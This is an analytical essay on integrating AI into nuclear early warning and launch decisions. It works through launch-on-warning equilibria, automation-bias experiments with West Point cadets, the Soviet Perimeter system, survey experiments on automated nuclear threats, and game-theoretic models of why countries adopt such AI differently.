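Even a state with no wish to attack endangers its rival if it launches on warning. Suppose two states with half-exposed forces each have the hypothetical detector, and each estimates a 0.15% chance of a deliberate attack during a given watch. An alarm is then 60% likely to be real, which is below the 68% threshold for launching, so both would wait.

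If A comes to believe that B would launch on any alarm, A must raise its estimate of the chance of being attacked from 0.15% to 0.25%, because B's detector gives a false alarm in 0.1% of watches. An alarm on A's side is then 71% likely to be real, so A will launch on any alarm too. B then has the same reason to launch on any alarm. The same software and the same chance of a deliberate attack therefore allow two equilibria, one in which both sides wait and one in which both launch on warning. If both launch on warning, the risk of accidental war is about 0.2% per watch, or roughly one in six over a 30-day crisis.

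A more accurate detector does not always make this pair of states safer. If AI cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.01%, an alarm becomes 94% likely to be real, and both states will launch when they get one, whatever each expects the other to do. The risk of accidental war is then 0.02% per watch. If the states were already launching on warning, this is a tenth of their previous risk, but if they had been waiting, the better detector creates a risk that did not exist before.

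The belief that starts this process can be wrong. Podvig writes that the Soviet Union never tried to explain its delayed-response procedures to the United States, which interpreted the Soviet build-up of the 1970s as an attempt to gain a first-strike capability. Shanahan thinks the mere perception that a state is bringing AI into nuclear command could be destabilising. In the example, a false rumour that B had begun to launch on its AI's alarms would affect A as much as a true one.

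Even if a state does not launch in response to a false alarm, it may put its forces on alert as a precaution, and its rival may see this as preparation for an attack. This would be inadvertent escalation, in which one side reads a deliberate act as more threatening than the other meant it to be. The rival would then think an attack more likely, so the next alarm from its own warning system would seem more credible.

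Launch on warning also leaves less time to correct a mistake. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East ran its combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. Every higher command centre received an alarm showing a missile attack from China. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. Under a launch-on-warning policy, the leadership might have had to decide before then whether to launch.

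### Automation bias in experiments

Soviet officers often distrusted their equipment. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty missile-force command centres an order to go on alert, and only one obeyed. Podvig believes the poor reliability of Soviet warning systems helped prevent disaster because operators expected malfunctions. A much more reliable AI system would give them less reason for doubt. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, even though people made the final decision to fire. Horowitz and colleagues report that army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question".

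In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people respond to a machine's advice. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones and completed five practice rounds with feedback. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, they saw a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep their answer or switch. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing, and made its advice right or wrong at random.

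Participants switched their answers 23% of the time. After advice from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Switching also varied with self-confidence. After AI advice, people who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had got every one right. These figures measure how much people relied on advice, and switching was often correct.

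A later experiment measured mistakes directly. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covered only aircraft that participants could identify by eye.

| | Cadets | Public |
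|---|---|---|
| Switched to follow wrong AI advice, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets' training may explain why they followed wrong advice less often, though the experiment cannot show this. Their estimated advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and AI background. The cadets were no more willing to accept good advice, although some may have ignored it because they were confident in their first answer.

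Cadets switched almost twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested. That is sensible if the tests were realistic, but an early-warning program could pass thousands of tests without ever facing a real attack. In the experiment, the AI's advice was wrong about half the time, whereas almost every peacetime nuclear alarm is false. The experiment also did not test whether people would miss an attack because the machine had raised no alarm.

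### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

Horowitz expects trust in a new military technology to pass through three stages. The first is overconfidence, when automation bias is most likely. The second is disappointment, or a "trust gap", in which the technology has improved but people still trust it less than they should. In the third, calibration, experience brings their expectations into line with its performance. His example of a trust gap is the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature.

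If he is right, the same technology could be dangerous when a military first adopts it and helpful years later. The table shows how leaders at each stage might interpret an alarm from the invented detector if their country has half-exposed forces. The overconfident leader assumes that any alarm has a 99% chance of being real. The distrustful leader thinks false alarms are ten times as common as they are.

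| Leader | Peacetime alarm | Crisis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 99%, launch | 99%, launch |
| Distrustful | 0.1%, wait | 50%, wait |
| Calibrated | 1%, wait | 91%, launch |

Overconfidence leads to the worst mistake, launching in peacetime on an alarm that is 99% likely to be false. Calibration prevents this, but it does not stop a leader with vulnerable forces from launching in a crisis. In this example, the distrustful leader is the least likely to start an accidental war. Horowitz accepts that a small trust gap could be a useful hedge in missile warning. At the second stage, he worries that leaders may ignore AI when it correctly identifies a warning as false. Kahn and colleagues describe a similar failure from 1988, when the combat system on the American warship *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian and the crew shot it down anyway.

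The three stages are a theory, and Horowitz notes that not every technology goes through them. His experiment with Kahn supports part of the theory, since people with the most AI background relied on AI advice the least. But people with the least background were slightly averse to AI, not overconfident. The experiment compared different people at one time rather than following them over several years.

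Calibration may also be harder to achieve in missile warning than elsewhere, because operators get little feedback. Over the years they will learn how often the system gives false alarms, but they will not find out whether it would miss a nuclear attack unless one happens.

### Does faster detection give leaders more time?

The optimistic case is that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks because, as *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) explains, it can process large amounts of data quickly. Horowitz adds that the time saved would let leaders think carefully instead of reacting on instinct. The 1978 alarm shows that a few minutes can matter. Earlier detection could also let radar confirm or contradict a satellite's warning before leaders had to decide.

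Horowitz does not measure how much time AI would save, and it may not be much. No software can detect a missile launch before it happens, and people still have to check the warning and assemble the leadership. If AI cut the time to classify a signal from two minutes to ten seconds (invented figures), leaders would gain less than two minutes.

According to Forden and colleagues, the Soviet Union built the Oko satellites to try to double its warning time, but within a year of entering service they produced the country's best-known false alarm. Podvig now doubts that the satellites gave leaders significantly more time.

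Extra minutes could also make launch on warning more practical. Soviet planners rejected that policy partly because their radars could not detect missiles early enough. Faster detection might have removed that obstacle. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green expect governments that doubt their second-strike capability to be the most willing to automate early warning. Those governments also have the strongest reason to launch before the enemy's missiles land.

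## Automated retaliation as a commitment

A government can automate the decision to fire as well as the warning that comes before it. The main strategic argument for automating the decision is that a machine might carry out a threat that a sensible leader would not, and that rivals who know this will be more careful. How much automation adds to deterrence depends partly on what the threat protects.

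### Why nuclear threats are hard to believe

Suppose one nuclear state has destroyed some of another's cities. Retaliation cannot bring them back, and it gives the attacker a reason to destroy the rest. A leader who cared only about future consequences would not retaliate, and an attacker who expected this would have little to fear.

This problem is smaller than it looks when the threat protects a state's own territory. In the first example of a disarming strike, a 9.5% chance of retaliation was enough to deter. If there is an 88% chance that some weapons survive, the victim has to be only about 11% likely to use them. Most attackers would expect a higher likelihood than that. *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson 2023) cites work by Rose McDermott and colleagues, who think revenge explains why leaders may readily retaliate when they have nothing to gain.

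Threats over smaller stakes are much harder to believe. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) gives the example of the French president Charles de Gaulle, who doubted that the United States would "trade New York for Paris". It is even harder to believe that a state would risk its own cities to keep land it has just seized. The paper also cites two sceptics, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful beyond self-defence.

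### The threat that leaves something to chance

The American economist Thomas Schelling proposed a way around this problem: a state that cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war can still take steps that make one more likely. This is brinkmanship, which means deliberately raising a shared risk of nuclear war until one side gives way. Schelling compared it to two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. A climber who cannot credibly threaten to jump can still put pressure on the other by stepping onto looser ground, where a slip could pull both over.

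For example, suppose nuclear war would do 100 units of harm to each side, and a disputed territory is worth 8 units to A and 5 to B. B would rather give up the territory than run a risk of war above 5%, while A would accept a risk of up to 8%. If A's actions create a 6% risk for as long as B resists, B does better by conceding. A gets the territory because it values it more, although neither side would choose war. But the risk has to be real, and if B misjudges it and holds out, both sides face it.

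Schelling also imagined a "little black box" that would start a war automatically under certain conditions. As Johnson explains, the more automatic the box is, the less reason a rival has to test its owner's nerve. Schwartz and Horowitz apply this idea to AI. A computer factors in the consequences of nuclear war only if someone programs it to, so switching on an automated launch system resembles throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken. Other ways for governments to commit to retaliation, such as making public threats, putting forces on hair-trigger alert or letting junior commanders launch, still require a person to decide to fire.

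A few analysts want the United States to build such a system in case its leaders are unable to retaliate, whereas Schelling's problem was that they might be unwilling. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the country might need an automated response based on AI, because hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could disable its command network before a president could react.

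### What the Soviet Union built

The closest real example is the Soviet Perimeter system, which was meant to send out a launch order by rocket if an attack silenced the leadership. According to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, it entered service in 1985, with three duty officers in a bunker beneath the Ural Mountains. Its sensors were designed to detect the flash, ground shaking and air pressure of nuclear explosions. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart but did not recognise the launches as a test of Perimeter. The nuclear analyst Blair (1993) later described them as an exercise of the system.

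Accounts differ on whether Perimeter needed a person to approve a launch. Blair called it a "doomsday machine" that could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead or cut off. Schwartz and Horowitz call it semi-autonomous, because it passed launch authority to an official in a protected bunker. According to Beudot, it could order a launch automatically or semi-automatically, depending on the setting. The difference matters because Soviet officers did not always act on their equipment's signals, as the mistaken alert order of the mid-1970s showed.

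Perimeter's purpose is also in dispute. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a Wired magazine report in which Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet missile officer, and Alexander Zheleznyakov deny that Perimeter was a traditional doomsday machine. They said its designers wanted to restrain their own side. A leader who knew that the country could hit back even after his death would feel less pressure to launch on a doubtful warning.

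In the earlier example of half-exposed forces, launching made sense only if an alarm was more than 68% likely to be real. If guaranteed retaliation improved the payoff from waiting through a real attack from −120 to −102, that threshold would rise to 96%. The leader would then wait even after the crisis alarm that was 91% likely to be real.

This explanation also fits the system's secrecy. A secret machine could reassure Soviet leaders, but it could not make Soviet threats more believable to Americans who did not know about it. But the explanation comes from people with a reason to defend Soviet decisions, and a government can build one machine for several purposes.

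In 1993 Blair wrote that Russia still spent heavily to keep Perimeter on alert. Johnson mentions media claims that Perimeter now uses AI but does not confirm them. By most accounts, the system would act only after nuclear explosions on Soviet or Russian soil, so it would not help in a contest over another country's territory. For that, a government would need a machine that fired when a rival crossed a lower threshold.

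### When both sides try to commit

If one side can gain by committing itself, the other may try to do the same. Baliga and Sjöström analyse this with a game based on a 1982 model by the economist Vincent Crawford. Two states each hold half of a territory. Each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to demand a larger share and attempt an irrevocable commitment, for example by moving in troops and staking its prestige on keeping them there. An automated nuclear response would be another way to make a commitment binding, although the game is not about AI.

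Each attempt succeeds with probability *q*. If neither succeeds, the border stays where it is. If only one succeeds, the other state must either concede or fight. If both succeed, the states go to war because neither can back down.

We can keep the payoffs from the earlier contest over territory, in which every attempt succeeds. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.3, and a successful state can demand 0.8 of the land. Suppose an attempt reduces the payoff of the state making it by 0.05.

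If the rival holds back, attempting a commitment changes a state's expected payoff by 0.3*q* − 0.05, because success raises its share from 0.5 to 0.8. If the rival also attempts one, the change is 0.3*q*(1 − *q*) − 0.05. Success then helps only if the rival's attempt fails, because a state whose rival has succeeded gets 0.2 whether it concedes or fights.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds, *q* | Gain if rival holds back | Gain if rival attempts | Equilibria | Chance of war |
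|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.020 | −0.023 | Neither attempts | 0% |
| 0.3 | +0.040 | +0.013 | Both attempt | 9% |
| 0.75 | +0.175 | +0.006 | Both attempt | 56% |
| 0.9 | +0.220 | −0.023 | Only A attempts, or only B does | 0% |
| | | | Each attempts with probability 91% | 66% |

When *q* is 0.3, each state does better by attempting a commitment whatever the other does. Both therefore attempt one, and war follows 9% of the time. Each state's expected payoff is about 0.42, compared with 0.5 if both held back. When *q* is 0.9, a state that expects its rival to attempt a commitment prefers to avoid the cost of attempting its own. In two equilibria, only one side attempts a commitment, and the other gives way if it succeeds. In a third, each side attempts one with a probability of about 91%, and the chance of war is about 66%.

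More reliable automation can therefore turn a game with one equilibrium into a game with several, once *q* passes about 0.79. Below that value, both sides keep making attempts, and better technology only raises the chance that both succeed. Above it, the two governments can avoid war, but only if they agree on which of them will hold back. If each wrongly expects the other to hold back, both make an attempt and the chance of war is 81%.

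Schelling compared this danger to haggling by letter, where the buyer and seller may each sign a final offer before the other's arrives, and then neither can change their offer. If one side could commit first and show the other that it had done so, the other would concede and there would be no war, so both sides would want to commit first.

These war probabilities assume that the loss from war is worth only 0.3 of the territory. If the loss is ten times the value of the whole territory, a state would concede everything rather than fight. Neither side attempts to commit when *q* is below 0.1, and above that there are again several equilibria. But when *q* is 0.9, in the equilibrium where both sides randomise, each attempts to commit only about 5% of the time, and the chance of war is 0.2%. Losses on a nuclear scale therefore make competing commitments rare, but they don't determine which side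 gives way.

Uncertainty can determine which outcome occurs, as it did in the attack game. Suppose each state privately knows its loss from attempting a commitment, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4. When *q* is 0.9 and the loss from war is 0.3, there is one equilibrium, in which each side attempts a commitment 42% of the time and the chance of war is 14%. If the loss from war rises to 0.4, the chance of war rises to 20%. This is because a rival that fears war more concedes more, so a successful commitment is worth more. The effect stops once the rival would already concede everything.

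### Experiments with Members of Parliament and the public

No state is known to have used automated nuclear launch to coerce another, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there, without mentioning nuclear weapons. Participants answered questions about this vague threat and then read a more explicit threat that Russia would immediately fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO ignored the warning.

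In one version of the explicit threat, people remained in control of the launch. In the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. Members of the public read one version, while the Members of Parliament (MPs) read both in random order.

Explicit threats worked better than vague ones in all three experiments. In the first, the share of participants who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing it fell from 54% to 45%. The next table shows what automation added to an explicit threat.

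| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No clear change (up 0.6 points) |
| Opposition to crossing the line | Up | No clear change | Up 0.18 on a 7-point scale |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Up more than 13 points | Up | No clear change (up 1.6 points) |

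In the first experiment, 20% of participants strongly opposed crossing the line under the automated threat, compared with 10.9% when Putin kept control. The second public sample also found the automated threat more believable, but was not clearly more willing to give in to it. MPs, by contrast, thought nuclear use about equally likely in both versions, but their support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower when the threat was automated, equivalent to ten or eleven of the 117 MPs.

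Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when facing a machine that nobody could reason with. They may also have felt that an unprecedented automated threat would make backing down easier to explain to voters. Johnson similarly argues that a state loses less reputation by retreating from a danger outside anyone's control. The experiments did not test either explanation. A small average shift among 117 people is also weak evidence that automation gives a state much leverage.

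The fear of accidents creates another difficulty, because a rival has a reason to comply only if complying makes it safer. In the first experiment, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line and by about 13 if it did not. Complying therefore reduced the perceived risk by no more than it would have without automation. Participants still became more opposed to crossing the line, perhaps because frightened people tend to avoid further risks.

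Explicit threats also provoked a backlash. Compared with the vague threat, they made the public see Russia as more dangerous, raised support for a significant increase in military spending and lowered support for giving up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automation did not clearly add to these effects. The backlash might matter less to a leader in a crisis, because a threat can work within days, while new military spending takes years to produce weapons.

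### Proving that nobody can switch it off

Participants in these experiments read that Russia had switched the system on. A real government would have to find this out about its rival. It would also have to believe that the rival's leaders could not switch the system off, because a threat they can cancel still depends on them.

Differences in the experiments' wording give a hint of how much the possibility of an override matters. Participants in the first experiment read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The second left this out to allow for an override, and the effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically clear. That may be a coincidence, since MPs read the softer wording and still showed an effect.

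It would be difficult to prove that software has no override. A government can show a bunker or test a missile, but to verify the software, inspectors would have to examine the code and make sure nobody changed it after they left. The owner would have good reasons to keep a secret override and to deny having one. If a rival suspects an override, the owner has taken on the risk of an accidental launch without gaining much credibility.

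An automated system with a cyber weakness could also invite the attack it is meant to deter, because a rival might think it could disable the system. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which many players who found a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system exploited it. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this advantage launched a nuclear attack.

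### Why leaders keep their hands free

Commitment works by removing options, which leaders usually want to keep. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, Pauly and McDermott note that leaders have historically resisted giving up control of nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Sechser find so few cases of leaders deliberately leaving something to chance that they refer to a "brinkmanship myth". American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did give some commanders authority to launch in certain circumstances, but a president can take back that authority, and an officer can decide not to use it. Four nuclear states have since committed to limiting AI in nuclear command.

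Leaders also share the risk of an accident. Suppose a government connects its weapons to the hypothetical detector from the early-warning discussion, which gives a false alarm in 0.1% of eight-hour watches. Over a 30-day crisis, the chance of at least one false alarm is 8.6%. If any false alarm would start a nuclear war, the system is worth switching on only if the expected gain exceeds 8.6% of the harm from that war. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% per watch would lower the chance of an accidental war to 0.9%, which might tempt a government that cared a great deal about the dispute.

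Perimeter was probably much less exposed to this danger, because it waited for several signs of nuclear explosions and for silence from the leadership. A machine that responds to aircraft or missile launches cannot wait for such strong evidence. Automation is therefore most dangerous in limited disputes, where it would also add most to a threat.

### People may be unpredictable enough

Schelling assumes that a sensible leader would always stop short of nuclear war, so the risk must come from something outside the leader's control. Pauly and McDermott reject this assumption. They argue that a rival can never be sure how a frightened, angry or humiliated person will act, and that this uncertainty makes nuclear threats believable even when leaders keep full control.

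They identify three sources of risk: accidents, leaders losing control of themselves, and leaders losing control of others. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had examples of the first and third. An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters that took off to meet it carried nuclear-tipped missiles. Soviet forces shot down another American spy plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission. Neither event started a war, because leaders still had to choose how to respond. In Schelling's cliff analogy, they were like a climber who slips, lands on a ledge, and then has to decide whether to climb back up.

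Emotion can push that choice in either direction. Anger makes people more willing to take risks and more confident of winning, while fear makes them more cautious. Leaders also tend to overestimate how well they can control events. In the earlier example, B would give up the territory if it saw more than a 5% risk of war. If B already thought there was a 10% chance that A's leader would lash out, A would gain nothing from a machine and would take on the risk of it causing an accident.

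The British experiments fit this argument. With Putin in control, MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5% if NATO crossed the line, and automation raised it to only 39.1%. Automation might make more difference for a leader whom rivals consider cautious. But Pauly and McDermott support their theory mainly with historical examples, which cannot show how often a rival backed down because it feared a leader's temper.

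### When more nuclear risk weakens the defender

Even if automation makes war more dangerous for both sides, the extra danger may not help the state that adopts it. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) models a dispute over something both sides value, but not enough to start a nuclear war deliberately. The defender first builds conventional forces, which determine its probability *p* of winning a conventional war. The challenger then decides whether to seize the disputed asset, and if it does, the defender either fights or gives way.

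Any war might turn nuclear by accident or through inadvertent escalation. Schram calls the rate at which this happens nuclear instability, *n*. Automating launch decisions, among other things, raises this rate. Evenly matched armies fight for longer, so their wars carry a greater total risk of turning nuclear.

The defender has to be willing to fight, and the challenger has to expect fighting to be worse than leaving the asset alone. Let both sides value the asset at *v*. Conventional fighting costs each side *c* per unit of time, and nuclear war costs each side *N*. With the model's scaling factor set to 1, deterrence requires both:

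*p* ≥ 1 − *v*/(*c* + *nN*), so that the defender will fight

*p* ≥ *v*/(*c* + *nN*), so that the challenger will hold back

The table shows the chance of winning a conventional war that the defender needs in order to deter the challenger. It uses invented values of 10 for *c* and 1,000 for *N*.

| Nuclear instability, *n* | Asset worth 12 to each side | Asset worth 8 to each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 60% | 60% |
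| 0.014 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.020 | 60% | 73% |

When the asset is worth 12 and *n* is below 0.014, the main obstacle to deterrence is the challenger's temptation. Extra nuclear risk makes the challenger more cautious, so the defender can deter it with a weaker army. Above 0.014, the obstacle is the defender's own reluctance to fight, and more risk makes deterrence harder. When the asset is worth only 8, the defender's reluctance is the obstacle throughout. These changes in risk are small. For a defender with a 60% chance of winning, doubling *n* from 0.010 to 0.020 raises the chance that a war turns nuclear from 0.24% to 0.48%.

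Schram thinks nuclear risk probably helped the West protect West Germany, which both sides valued highly. In Vietnam, using small nuclear weapons might have forced the United States to commit more conventional forces, because the war would have become too dangerous to fight with the forces it had. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it. The model also predicts fewer wars as nuclear instability rises, although some wars are avoided because defenders give way.

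A supporter of automation could point out that the defender's reluctance would not matter if a true doomsday machine responded to the seizure itself with a nuclear launch, because the defender could no longer give way. But a government that automated only part of its nuclear command would still have to decide whether to enter the conventional war, and the added danger would give it a reason to stay out.

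In an extension, the defender can choose the level of nuclear instability. It raises the level when the challenger's temptation is the main obstacle to deterrence and lowers it when the obstacle is its own reluctance. The basic model has essentially one equilibrium for each set of values, because the two sides move in turn and each knows what the other has done. Governments could therefore make different choices about automation and still behave predictably. In the commitment game, reliable automation does not determine a single outcome, because each side chooses without seeing the other's choice.

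## Why countries adopt AI differently and how their choices interact

A government deciding how much AI to put into its nuclear forces has to weigh the risk of accidents against the protection AI might offer. It also has to guess what its rivals will do, because software it had considered too dangerous may seem necessary once an adversary has it.

### The adoption game

Suppose two states each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to adopt a risky use of AI, such as warning software that leaves officers little time to check an alarm. The payoffs in this example are invented. If both refrain, each gets 0. A state that adopts alone gains *g*, perhaps because more of its weapons could escape an attack, but loses 2 because of the extra danger of accidental war. A state that refrains while its rival adopts loses *d*. If both adopt, neither gains an edge, and each gets −3 because it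 can now be harmed by the other side's errors as well as its own.

| | Rival refrains | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **Refrain** | 0 | −*d* |
| **Adopt** | *g* − 2 | −3 |

A state does better to adopt AI when *g* is above 2 if its rival refrains, and when *d* is above 3 if its rival adopts. These thresholds divide states into three kinds.

| Kind of state | *g* | *d* | If the rival refrains | If the rival adopts |
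|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 1 | 2 | Refrains (0 beats −1) | Refrains (−2 beats −3) |
| Intermediate | 1 | 4 | Refrains (0 beats −1) | Adopts (−3 beats −4) |
| Insecure | 3 | 4 | Adopts (1 beats 0) | Adopts (−3 beats −4) |

A secure state never adopts AI, an insecure state always does, and an intermediate state copies its rival. (A state with a *g* of 3 and a *d* of 2 would do the opposite of its rival, making adoption a strategic substitute.) The next table shows the equilibria for each pairing of these three types, leaving out those in which states choose at random.

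| Pair | Who adopts in equilibrium | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Secure and secure | Neither | 0, 0 |
| Secure and intermediate | Neither | 0, 0 |
| Secure and insecure | Only the insecure state | −2, 1 |
| Intermediate and intermediate | Neither, or both | 0, 0 or −3, −3 |
| Intermediate and insecure | Both | −3, −3 |
| Insecure and insecure | Both | −3, −3 |

Two insecure states face a prisoner's dilemma. Both adopt and get a payoff of −3, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Two intermediate states face a stag hunt, in which each adopts if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to adopt. When a secure state faces an insecure one, only the insecure state adopts, and neither has a reason to change. A lasting difference in AI adoption between two countries therefore doesn't have to mean that one has made a mistake or is about to catch up.

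Five of the six pairs of state types have a single outcome, so anyone who knows both states' types can usually predict which will adopt AI. But governments may not know each other's types. If two intermediate states each think there is a 60% chance that the other is insecure, both adopt. Reversing course would then be hard, because a state that gave up its system alone would see its payoff fall from −3 to −4.

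### Confidence in the second strike

Horowitz offers a theory of why countries fall into different groups, though he does not use this game. He argues that the more confident a nuclear-armed state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to integrate AI in ways that could make a war escalate at machine speed. A state whose submarines will survive an attack gains little from a faster or more automatic response, so its *g* is low. It also has less to fear from a rival's AI, so its *d* is low too.

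Horowitz thinks this may explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the core of the nuclear system. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then led the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, said the Air Force planned to put a crew in the new B-21 bomber and that he liked having a "man in the loop", especially for nuclear missions. Russian sources, by contrast, have speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers, and Russia has announced an uncrewed underwater craft, Poseidon. Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation tempting because they see their nuclear forces as highly vulnerable.

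Russia fits the theory less neatly than it first appears. It has more than 4,000 warheads, so it is hard to explain its insecurity as doubt about whether any would survive an attack. Horowitz's explanation is instead that Russia considers its conventional forces inferior to America's and so might have to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. An article in War on the Rocks describes Russia's new underwater drones and nuclear-powered cruise missiles as ways around missile defences, which suggests that Russia may also worry that missiles that survive an attack won't get through.

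An insecure country does not have to adopt risky AI if it can protect its forces in another way. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) describes a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. The report warned that AI and better sensors could threaten American missile submarines and suggested exploring missiles that move by road. In the game, a new missile that cut *d* from 4 to 2 would turn an intermediate state into a secure one without automation. A poorer country may not have that choice, which is another reason to watch Pakistan and North Korea.

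Some uses of AI could also make a country more secure. Horowitz points out that an uncrewed submarine able to stay at sea for months might give a small nuclear power a more reliable second strike than vessels that keep returning to port. But no crew would be on board to make a judgement if something went wrong in a crisis.

### Autocrats and unreliable soldiers

Horowitz's second argument concerns regime type. He suspects that autocracies will accept more risk when they put AI into their nuclear forces. Autocrats often distrust their own armed forces, and some promote officers for loyalty instead of skill to prevent coups. AI could let a small group of loyalists run large robotic forces from a central command post. In the nuclear case, an autocrat might welcome a system with fewer people who could disobey an order to launch.

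This motive would exist even without a foreign threat. Suppose greater personal control is worth 1.5 to a ruler whose forces are otherwise secure. If the rival has not adopted, adopting gives the ruler 1 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5, compared with 0 for not adopting. If the rival has adopted, adopting gives −1.5, compared with −2. The ruler therefore adopts whatever the rival does, and reassurance from the rival would not change that.

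Autocrats may not reason this way. A ruler who replaces officers with software comes to depend on the people who write and maintain it, and they could be disloyal too. Horowitz himself thinks autocrats may at first be sceptical, because they want to control the use of force themselves rather than delegate it to a machine. Many also keep several rival armed forces so that none can seize power, which works against centralisation. He adds that Leninist regimes such as China's tend not to do this, so they may be especially drawn to centralised control.

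China is the best test of which argument matters more. Both imply restraint for the United States and risk for North Korea and Russia, but they conflict for China, an autocracy with a growing arsenal. If second-strike confidence matters most, China should become more cautious about AI as its forces become harder to destroy, but if regime type matters most, it should not. A US-commissioned report that Saalman cites suggests that in a nuclear campaign, the top military leadership in Beijing would probably send orders directly to the launch units, bypassing the joint command. If so, China has already largely centralised its nuclear command without AI.

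### Policies, plans and systems

Public evidence on these theories covers what a government has promised, what its officials or experts would like to do, and what its forces have, and these three are easy to confuse. The promises below come mostly from the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. The rest draws on Saalman, Zatsepina, and Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, as well as evidence from earlier sections.

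| Country | Declared policy | Stated plans or interests | Systems on the public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing presidential decisions on nuclear use (May 2026) | AI to speed up human decision-making | AI in warhead research and maintenance; tests of AI-piloted aircraft alongside nuclear-capable ones |
| Russia | Human judgement plays a decisive role, with oversight by top leaders (2026) | AI to analyse events for decisions on nuclear forces, with officials deciding (ministry experts, 2021) | Perimeter, with no confirmed use of AI; Poseidon, status disputed |
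| China | Human control of all "relevant weapons systems" (November 2025) | No official plan for AI in nuclear command; debate among academics | Reported research on predicting the paths of hypersonic weapons |
| India | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" (February 2026) | AI for borders, counterterrorism and conventional war | AI in missile production and warship management |
| Pakistan | Supports meaningful human control over nuclear use | Warns of miscalculation and accidents | No nuclear use identified |
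| North Korea | None listed | Unknown | Unknown |

Promises of human control do not vary with a country's security as Horowitz's theory might suggest. Pakistan, which he considers relatively vulnerable, supports human control and urges every nuclear-weapon state to endorse it. But such promises are easy to make, and these are vague. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions and no agreed limits on how AI may assist nuclear operations. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) likewise describes limited clarity about what "human control" means.

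Countries also word their positions differently. The American promise covers actions that inform the president's decision as well as those that carry it out, so in principle it includes early warning. India's statement mentions only decisions, as did a joint American and Chinese statement in 2024. China's 2025 document is broader but does not name nuclear weapons. Russia has objected to the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define it.

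Stated plans fit Horowitz's theory a little better, mainly because of Russia. In a 2025 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani noted that recent American and Chinese AI policies did not mention nuclear command. They could not tell whether the governments had neglected the subject or were being deliberately ambiguous. Declared positions can also change quickly. In February 2026, Saalman thought it unclear whether the United States still held to its 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop, and described Indian officials as unwilling to discuss AI and nuclear weapons at all. India's foreign secretary made his statement that same month, and the Trump administration renewed the promise in May.

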